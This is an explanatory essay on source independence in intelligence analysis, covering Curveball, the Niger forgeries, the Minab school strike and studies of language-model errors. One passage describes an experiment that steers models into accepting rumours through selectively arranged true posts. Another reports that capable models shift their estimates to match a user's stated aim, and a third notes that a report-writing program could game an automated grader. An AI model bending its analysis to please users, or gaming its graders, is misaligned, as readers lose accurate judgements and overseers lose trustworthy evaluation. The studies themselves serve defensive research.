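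At a meeting in December 2002, the CIA manager argued against using Curveball's information, and an analyst defended it. The official who had called the meeting wrote a summary that played down the objections. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, disputed the division chief's account of having warned them. The commission found no evidence that anyone warned Powell.

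After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons factories. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May.

Britain had much the same problem. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), from Lord Butler's inquiry, found that one source had provided the vast majority of British intelligence on the mobile factories. His reports reached Britain through another country's intelligence service, and he was evidently Curveball. British and American agreement about the factories was therefore worth little more than either country's view alone.

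In September 2002 a new informant told the British about mobile fermentation systems, supposedly for making animal feed. He was suspicious of them but did not connect them with biological weapons. The committee called this "a degree of corroboration", but the government told the public that recent intelligence "confirms" the existence of mobile facilities.

Passing reports between services had also introduced an error. Curveball's account implied that the factories would make a wet slurry unsuitable for stockpiling, but the reports that reached Britain got this detail wrong. The committee concluded that if Britain had had direct access to Curveball, it would not have had its main evidence that Iraq held recently made stocks.

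### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports on a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that they were genuine. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months and meanwhile kept citing the uranium story without mentioning the doubts.

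The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. In April 2003 the CIA withdrew its three original reports after concluding that they drew on the forgeries.

By then the story appeared to have a second source. The British government had said in September 2002 that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush cited the British in his State of the Union address.

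Whether Britain's evidence was separate is disputed. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that the British claim was well-founded. Britain had intelligence from several sources, some of it about the Democratic Republic of Congo rather than Niger, and did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, so the committee held that the forgery did not undermine the assessment. The American political website Talking Points Memo objected that the more important of two British reports was a written summary of the forged documents, which Italy had also given to the Americans.

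An agency can rely on a forgery it has never seen, so Britain's lack of the documents proves little. The CIA received its three reports, which depended on the documents, months before the documents reached the embassy. Britain's claim therefore depends on how separate its other sources were, which outsiders cannot check.

All sides agree that an Iraqi envoy visited Niger in 1999. Uranium makes up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports, so it was reasonable to suspect that he went to buy some. Iraq said he had gone to deliver an invitation to Niger's president. The visit made the forged contract more believable but corroborated it only weakly, because a forger who knew about the visit could have written the contract to fit it.

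### Whether different models make different mistakes

An agency could seek independent opinions by giving the same material to language models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such opinions differ, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It looks at cases where two models were both wrong and how often they chose the same wrong answer. Models choosing wrong answers at random would sometimes agree, so the observed rate of agreement should be compared with the rate expected by chance.

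| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did models with the same underlying design, but these effects were fairly small. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a design about 8. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even across different companies and designs. On the second leaderboard, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

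These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a multiple-choice test gives every model the same tempting wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one of them, and some of the agreement came from flawed questions. A good decoy in an intelligence file, for example, can mislead models in a similar way.

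More recent results suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but wrong answers often won the vote.

### Leading questions

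Models can also share an error because someone asked them all the same leading question. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models made-up price data for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. The researchers had built price rises of about 7–10% into three of the six hospital departments and none into the others, so they knew the right answer.

In a neutral prompt, Allen and Peterson asked models to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In two others, they wrote "I want to show" that hospitals do this, or that they do not. The data and the statistical question stayed the same. They ran each prompt 15 or 30 times per model, then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

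The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often changed their estimates most when the user wanted to show no price rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects in the second case. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at working out what the user wants.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. The phrase "I want to show" can reasonably be read as a request to argue one side, although a good analyst would still refuse to change the numbers. The stability measure divides the change in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate, so it is less reliable for models whose neutral estimates were erratic. Newer models have replaced those tested, and the task was statistical analysis, not weighing intelligence reports.

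Still, the experiment shows how agreement between models can be misleading. If an officer asks five models to show that a brigade is preparing to fire, the wording may bias all five toward that conclusion. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. An agency could do this with little effort, and a conclusion that changed with the wording would need a closer look.

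### True statements and unsupported conclusions

An opponent may be able to control the material even without controlling the question. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could mislead models without telling them anything false. The study used 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. A group of AI agents selected true information about each event and arranged it into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact.

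For example, some posts placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, and later ones reported his death. A model inferred that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

Fourteen models each read the posts and wrote a report before learning which rumour the researchers were testing. They then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the 14 accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The full procedure seems to have raised acceptance. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77% with the full procedure but 27% when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt.

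Reviewing the results did not help much. When five runs of a model voted, the majority accepted between 60% and 75% of rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model read the posts and all five reports, it accepted between 58% and 70%. The five runs had all read the same posts, just as the ten services had all spoken to one guard, so the runs' agreement showed only what the posts suggested.

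These percentages probably overstate the danger from current systems. Most of the models were old or small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and so was the model that reviewed the reports. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so accepting a rumour was unjustified but not always mistaken.

Hu and colleagues also tried a remedy, a monitor that warned the model when no single post directly established the conclusion. The model could also answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by between 6 and 29 percentage points, but much of the gain may have come from the models becoming more cautious in general. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and counted any refusal to accept a rumour as correct, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68% and 77% when the researchers replaced real names with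 fictional ones, and lower with the real names.

The monitor also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims in the version with real names. This is a weakness for intelligence work because analysts often have to reach a sound conclusion from several reports, none of which establishes it alone. A warning should therefore prompt someone to check the links between reports rather than reject the conclusion.

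### Flooding and recycled summaries

Language models make it easy to produce many reports that look independent. Suppose twenty social media accounts describe a missile convoy, and an analyst gives each post a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the twenty ratios gives about 3,300. But suppose there is a 1% chance that, if there were no convoy, an opponent would fake all twenty posts. The probability of seeing these posts without a convoy is then at least 1%, so their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100.

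More posts do not raise that limit if the opponent could fake those too. If cheaper text generation increases the chance of a faked flood to 10%, the limit falls to 10. For a convoy with a prior probability of 1%, the posts could then raise the probability to at most about 9%, down from about 50%.

Public posts therefore become weaker evidence as they become easier to fake, even when the posts in question are genuine. One satellite image could be stronger evidence than a thousand more posts, unless the opponent could also have staged what it shows. Flooding may not always persuade, though, since in one test by Hu and colleagues, acceptance peaked at a moderate number of posts and then fell.

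An agency can also flood itself with repeats of one report by accident. Suppose ten offices each have a program that writes a daily summary and saves it in a shared database. If every summary mentions the same report, after a week the database will contain the original and 70 summaries that mention it. A program that then searches the database may find 71 documents in agreement. The summaries' different wording makes the repetition hard to spot, and they may leave out a caveat that was in the original.

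Withdrawing the original would also mean correcting 70 other documents. Defense HUMINT failed to attach a warning to one report. Hu and colleagues warn about recirculated summaries, but their experiment included only one round of review, so it does not measure how quickly recirculation would distort an agency's judgement.

### What several models and better records can restore

Using several models helps when their mistakes differ. If one model misreads a date at random, another will probably read it correctly. Models from different companies may also share fewer misconceptions, although Kim's results suggest that changing supplier removes only a small part of the overlap. Combining models cannot correct a lie in a document they all read.

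An agency can measure the overlap on cases where it already knows the answer. Suppose it gives two detection programs pictures of 1,000 launchers and 1,000 trucks. Each program flags 900 launchers and 100 trucks, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 9. Both programs flag 850 of the same launchers and 60 of the same trucks. The second program therefore flags 94% of the launchers that the first flagged and 60% of the trucks that the first flagged. When the first program has already flagged a vehicle, a flag from the second has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

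At the depot, one flag gave a 50% probability that a vehicle was a launcher. A second flag would raise this probability to 90% if it were independent of the first, but with these programs it would raise it to only about 61%. The agency would have to repeat the measurement when it changed either program or searched different terrain. It would also need to include the kinds of decoys an opponent might use, because two programs that rarely fail together on ordinary trucks might both fail on a good decoy.

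Disagreement between models is often more useful than a majority vote. In the test on Colombian law, at least one model was nearly always right, so a human reviewer could use disagreements to decide where to look. Agreement should not exempt a case from review, since the models may all have made the same mistake.

If each report carries a provenance record with a permanent identifier for its original source, software can group the 71 documents in the database and show the analyst that they all come from one report. It can also warn everyone who used that report if the agency withdraws it. Hu and colleagues suggest recording which connections a model inferred, so that later readers do not mistake them for something a source reported.

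Intelligence services hide their sources' identities for good reason, but this makes it hard to tell when reports share a source. A coded identifier could reveal that two services are using the same person without naming him, but both would have to agree to share it. It would not reveal that two people had heard the same rumour or that an opponent had coached them both. For example, two services could have received the forged Niger contract from different people, and each could have accurately recorded who supplied it.

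Analysts also have to tell readers what their source records show. The analysts who worked on Curveball knew that he had supplied almost all the reports on mobile factories, but the estimate's readers could not tell this from its reference to multiple sources. They would have learned far more from a sentence saying that one man, whom the CIA had not been able to question, had supplied about 100 of the 103 or so reports.

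When a judgement depends on one source, an agency usually learns more by finding evidence the source could not have influenced than by asking another model to read the same reports. Curveball's travel records and his former supervisors did more to expose him than any rereading of his claims.

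## Outdated evidence and missing warnings: the Minab school strike

An analyst who goes looking for independent evidence will often find nothing, and then has to decide what the nothing is worth. A null result, meaning a search that finds nothing, counts against a hypothesis only as far as the search would have found something had the hypothesis been true. Its likelihood ratio is

chance of finding nothing if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is false

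Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a brigade has hidden launchers in a wood. On a clear day, a program that searches satellite images would flag the launchers 90% of the time and flag something in an empty wood 10% of the time. If it flags nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, and the probability that the wood contains launchers falls to 10%.

Under thick cloud, the program might flag launchers only 15% of the time, with the false alarm rate unchanged. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.94, which lowers the probability that launchers are present only from 50% to about 49%. The analyst receives the same empty report whether the sky is clear or cloudy, so the report is of little use unless it includes the chance that the program would have detected a launcher. Repeating the search helps only if the misses have different causes. A camouflage net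 that hides a launcher from one satellite pass will probably hide it from the next ten.

### Iraq's missing stockpiles

People can give a null result too little weight as well as too much. In a joint estimate in October 2002, American agencies judged that they were seeing only part of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq worked so hard at denial and deception. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and made 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003. They found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles. American officials argued that Iraq was hiding its weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had said in 2002 that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is true only when a search would have found nothing whether or not the weapons existed.

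The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years after the 1991 Gulf War. Curveball's account of mobile factories was also easy to believe, because a factory on a truck would explain why nobody had found one.

A made-up example shows how the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose an analyst starts with a 60% probability that Iraq has stockpiles that inspectors could find, a 20% probability that it has stockpiles hidden too well to find, and a 20% probability that it has none. Inspectors would find the first kind 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the odds of the three possibilities become 6 to 20 to 20. The probability that Iraq has stockpiles falls from 80% to 57%, but the probability that they are well hidden, if it does have them, rises from 25% to 77%.

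An analyst who is already certain that the weapons exist will notice only the second change and take every empty warehouse as further proof of concealment. Jervis, whose book on the shah's fall also covers Iraq, argued that analysts paid too little attention to the absence of reports that should have existed. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

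### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base that was also under attack. Video and missile fragments pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles. Among the countries at war, only the United States is known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security. In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had also found the United States responsible (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, republished by Oman Observer, 2026).

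Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, and put the total between 157 and 168. These figures come from an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The UN figures match Airwars' count of named victims exactly, so the two counts may not be independent. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

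Iranian officials said at least 175 people died. CNN, citing Iranian state media, reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, but the AP gives 168 as state media's total, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The Airwars figure is probably the most reliable because it is based on victims' names.

The building had once been part of the base. According to the Times, a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

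According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, one analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB, the official target database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Defense One reports that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. However, combining those systems does not correct the underlying records.

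Reports differ on how old the evidence was. Some of CNN's sources described decade-old intelligence, while the New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, put the age of the imagery at seven years. If the Times is right, the imagery dates from about 2019 and should already have shown the play area. In that case the imagery was good enough to reveal a school, but the label someone had attached to the site years earlier was outdated.

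### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Some warnings did reach people who could have acted on them. In a July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen says senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

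Other outlets add details from CNN's reporting but do not independently confirm it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for targets, so analysts updated the most threatening mobile targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and did not update many lower-priority ones.

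A warning that appears on most of a list is easy to ignore because it does little to identify which entries are wrong. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 targets carry an "old data" warning and that 20 targets, all among those 800, have become civilian sites. A target with the warning has a 2.5% chance of being a civilian site, compared with 2% for the list as a whole.

It would still be a good reason to check all 800. At two hours each, the checks would take 1,600 hours, or eight hours apiece for 200 analysts. That is 80 hours for each civilian site found, which is very little if a mistake could kill more than a hundred people. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a thorough check of the first day's targets was feasible. The Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with military commands.

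The pace commanders had set left little time. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Silences that meant nothing

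Other warnings never came, and their absence could easily have seemed reassuring. A US official told the AP that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. An officer who opened the database would have found no correction, but that was not evidence that the building wasn't a school, because the analyst's note was somewhere else.

The military also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP it was well known that the list was out of date. Congress created the center to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the center sharply, and Bryant said its work on updating the already outdated lists stopped.

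Bloomberg published a detailed account of the internal inquiry in September 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of that account, reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Even ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets in a day, but they could have started with those closest to homes and public buildings.

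The newsletter also says that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven raised no flag for Minab. Anyone who expected such a warning would have treated the lack of a flag as evidence that the file was sound. If Maven did not check for these problems, the lack of a flag had a likelihood ratio of 1. More than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so a misunderstanding about what it checks could affect many decisions.

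Suppose there is a 2% chance that a listed site has become civilian. If four independent checks would each catch such a site 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000 when none of them flags the site. If none of the checks could have caught the change, the chance is still 2%. In that case, a commander who trusted the checks would expect no civilian sites on a list of 1,000 targets, when there would be about 20.

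### Where the fault lay

Early accounts blamed people and their records. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) drew the same conclusion from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which analysts choose in advance, and had probably been on a list the United States compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI might even have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

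The military had made this kind of mistake long before it used AI to plan strikes. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases used to check targets still listed the embassy's old address, so they gave no warning. Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", according to the Times article in the Oman Observer.

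The normal procedure, as Albergotti describes it, also has a weakness. Human reviewers look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare recent satellite images with older ones. At Minab, the anomaly was that the site had changed, which a reviewer would have seen only by comparing the images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison.

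In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published in Lawfare, law professor Crootof (2026) blames the way the Pentagon chooses targets and thinks it matters less whether AI took part. She argues that AI can multiply old errors and add new ones, so an organisation that uses it needs a better decision process, but the Pentagon had dismantled much of its own. She cites research finding that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

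Later reporting supports her. The formal process for vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional, according to The Decoder, and nobody has established whether Central Command used it before the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

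AI has a larger role in Bloomberg's account. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among its recommended targets. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. The newsletter's headline says the Pentagon blames AI, but the text lists overreliance on AI as one of three failures, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

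Accounts also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven was not meant to find such deficiencies, the lack of a warning about Minab was no reason to trust the intelligence, and the people who relied on Maven should have been told so. After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir added a feature that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not settle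 who was at fault, because a company can improve a product that was not defective.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The building was on the list because of the old label, and it stayed there because of the decision to go ahead without updating the data. The evidence that AI made the outcome worse is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. If commanders had already bypassed warnings about old data, as CNN's sources claim, they might have bypassed one from Maven too. But a specific warning that this building had a playground would have been much harder to dismiss than a general reminder that the records were old.

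### How a judgement ages

Evidence about how people use a building weakens with time, even if it was once excellent. If a fraction r of such buildings change use each year, and few change back, then after t years without a new look

probability that it is military now = probability that it was military × (1 − r)ᵗ

Suppose an analyst was 99% sure that a building was military, and 1% of such buildings change use each year. After ten years, the probability that the building is military falls to about 90%. In a list of 1,000 such buildings, about 105 would not be military. Many might be empty or have other civilian uses, but a few could be schools or clinics.

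How long evidence remains sufficient depends on the action it has to justify. If bombing a civilian site is 49 times as bad as sparing a military one, a strike requires at least 98% confidence that the site is military. The analyst's judgement would meet that threshold for about a year and then fall below it, even though nothing in the file had changed. The same judgement would justify another satellite pass for decades.

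Evidence about mobile targets goes out of date much faster than evidence about fixed ones. A launcher can drive away within the hour, so it was reasonable to update mobile targets first, but that did not justify striking fixed targets without checking them. A building will still be there the next day, so a short delay usually does little harm, although ships at a naval base might leave in the meantime.

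Old evidence can also look current if software records each review or transfer as an update, even when nobody has examined the site for years. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the Minab building several times without anyone updating the database. A fast system can turn a decade-old judgement into a strike plan within minutes, without anyone deciding whether it is still true. A target file therefore needs to show both when the latest image was taken and when somebody last judged what the building was. Software could block a strike when either date is older than the threshold allows, and commanders would have to record their reasons for overriding it.

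### What is officially known

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reported, and no official American account was public at the start of December. A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, according to Cohen. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

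President Trump told reporters in the summer that he did not think the United States had hit the school, but later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike. The UN mission reported that two American cruise missiles hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Most of what outsiders know about the American side of the mistake therefore comes from unnamed officials. CNN, the AP, Bloomberg and the two Times newspapers broadly agree about the old records, but readers cannot tell how many of them spoke to the same people.

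The military has also skipped a review that might have produced better evidence. The DIA almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence after a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered it to do so for Minab, according to Cohen. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but another source said the two could have run at the same time.

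Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The Minab error came to light because the strike killed more than a hundred children in a recognisable building. If another missile hit an empty workshop that the database still listed as a barracks, probably nobody reported it. Unless somebody has gone back to check the other targets, the lack of known mistakes among them is weak evidence that their records were sound.

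## Whether analytic standards work, and whether machines can meet them

Checking past results is also the only way to learn whether analytic standards such as Directive 203 work. A standard can ensure a sound process, an honest statement of uncertainty or a correct answer, and an analyst can achieve any one of these without the others. The analyst who called the vehicle at the depot "very likely" a launcher put the probability at about 83%. If that analyst makes 100 equally careful judgements at that probability, about 17 should be wrong, even though the work was sound and the stated uncertainty was accurate.

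A single success or failure is therefore poor evidence about a standard. A proper test would score many judgements against what happened and compare the results with those of analysts who worked without the standard. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Directive 203 as a whole, but researchers have studied parts of the problem.

### How often analysts are right

The best data on accuracy come from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts had given each forecast a probability out of ten, so "very unlikely" might be 1/10. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then judged whether each forecast had come true.

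If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction that the event would happen, the analysts were right 94% of the time. The study's figures imply that someone who always predicted the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time.

The analysts were also well calibrated, meaning that events they rated at 75%, for example, happened about that often. The typical gap was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident, especially on hard and important questions, perhaps because they expected to have to defend those forecasts. Moving the forecasts towards the extremes, such as changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, cut the gap to under 5 points. However, Mandel and Barnes chose the size of this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

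The 94% figure is also approximate. The two experts disagreed on one in ten of the forecasts they both scored, although the study later left out cases with ambiguous outcomes. Only about two-thirds of the unconditional forecasts in the reports could be scored, because analysts had worded some too loosely ("could", "might") and the outcomes of others were unclear. Treating the loosely worded forecasts as 50% forecasts made the overall score only slightly worse.

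The study covered only forecasts, which is a more serious limit for our purposes. About a quarter of the judgements in the reports explained past or current events, and nobody scored those. The mistakes about Iraq's mobile factories and the Minab school both concerned the present, so a good forecasting record would have been little protection against either.

The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether any particular standard made these analysts accurate. They may have been accurate because they knew their region, or because managers and colleagues questioned their drafts. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most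 intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

### Whether readers understand the stated uncertainty

Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55–80%, but the definition helps only if readers understand the word that way. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale and found that it produced too little shared understanding. However, they marked readers down for giving a narrower range within the official one, such as 60–70% for "likely". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) rescored the data without that penalty. Agreement rose, but the official scale still did worse than printing the numbers beside the words, as in "likely (55–80%)", which an agency could easily do.

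Vague reports are also hard to score. In 2018, two researchers compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on the outcomes of events. The reports rarely gave numbers, so the researchers asked analysts to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. The market appeared more accurate. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* points out that the analysts' estimates closely tracked their own opinions, and that the analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. It is therefore hard to know whether the study measured the accuracy of the reports or of the analysts who read them.

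Daniel Irwin and David Mandel made a related criticism in 2019, arguing that the Admiralty Code and similar rating schemes hide subjective judgements behind official-looking grades instead of helping people make better ones. Suppose two officers each grade a report 2, "probably true", but one means a 60% probability and the other means 85%. Those probabilities equal odds of 1.5 to 1 and almost 6 to 1. An analyst who sees only the grade cannot tell which probability an officer meant.

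Irwin and Mandel propose that graders state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with analysts, and revise the rating when new information arrives. Researchers could then check graders against the facts, as Mandel and Barnes did with forecasters. Like a detection program's score, the number would mean little until someone had checked it.

### Whether reviewers agree about good analysis

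An office in ODNI checks finished reports against Directive 203, using a rubric that describes poor, fair, good and excellent work for most of the nine standards. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people using this rubric would give the same report similar marks. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays received two hours of training, and each then rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against eight of the standards. The study left out the standard on consistency with earlier judgements, because the invented problems had none.

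The table shows the reliability of the marks on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the study, values below 0.40 count as poor and values above 0.75 count as excellent.

| Number of raters whose marks are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

One person's rating of a report is therefore not very reliable. Dropping the standard on maps and other visual material improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters, and raised it to 0.76 for three raters.

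These raters had never worked with the rubric before, and real reports are harder to judge than self-contained exercises. Marcoci and colleagues saw no obvious reason to expect novice professionals to do noticeably better, but nobody had tested experienced ones.

Agreement is also necessary but not sufficient, since three raters can agree on the wrong mark. Some raters complained that the rubric rewarded reports for putting information under separate headings, even when they did it badly. One pointed out that an analyst could get a "fair" for giving a probability without explaining it, but would lose marks for trying to explain it and getting it wrong.

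For the accuracy standard, reviewers using the rubric rate only whether a judgement is "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", and the last gets the most marks. A clear, unconditional judgement can therefore get full marks for accuracy even if it is false. This is partly unavoidable because reviewers seldom know the truth when a report comes out, but it means that even high-scoring judgements need to be checked later to see whether they were right.

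Human raters would struggle to keep up with machine-written reports. The raters each scored 64 reports in four days, or about 16 a day. If every report needed three raters, an agency that produced 1,000 machine-written reports a day would need almost 190 full-time raters. It would have to check only a sample or have another program do the rating.

The CIA already expects AI to compare drafts with tradecraft standards. A program that gave the same report the same mark every time would look perfectly reliable, but it could still be basing its marks on headings rather than the analysis. If another program wrote the reports and learned what earned high marks, it would soon produce excellent headings without necessarily improving the analysis. Running three copies of the rating program would not solve this, because they would share the same mistakes.

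### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysts also use set procedures called structured analytic techniques to organise their thinking. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. It works like this:

1. List the possible explanations. Only one should be able to be true, and together they should cover every possibility.
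2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how well each pair fits, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses about equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.
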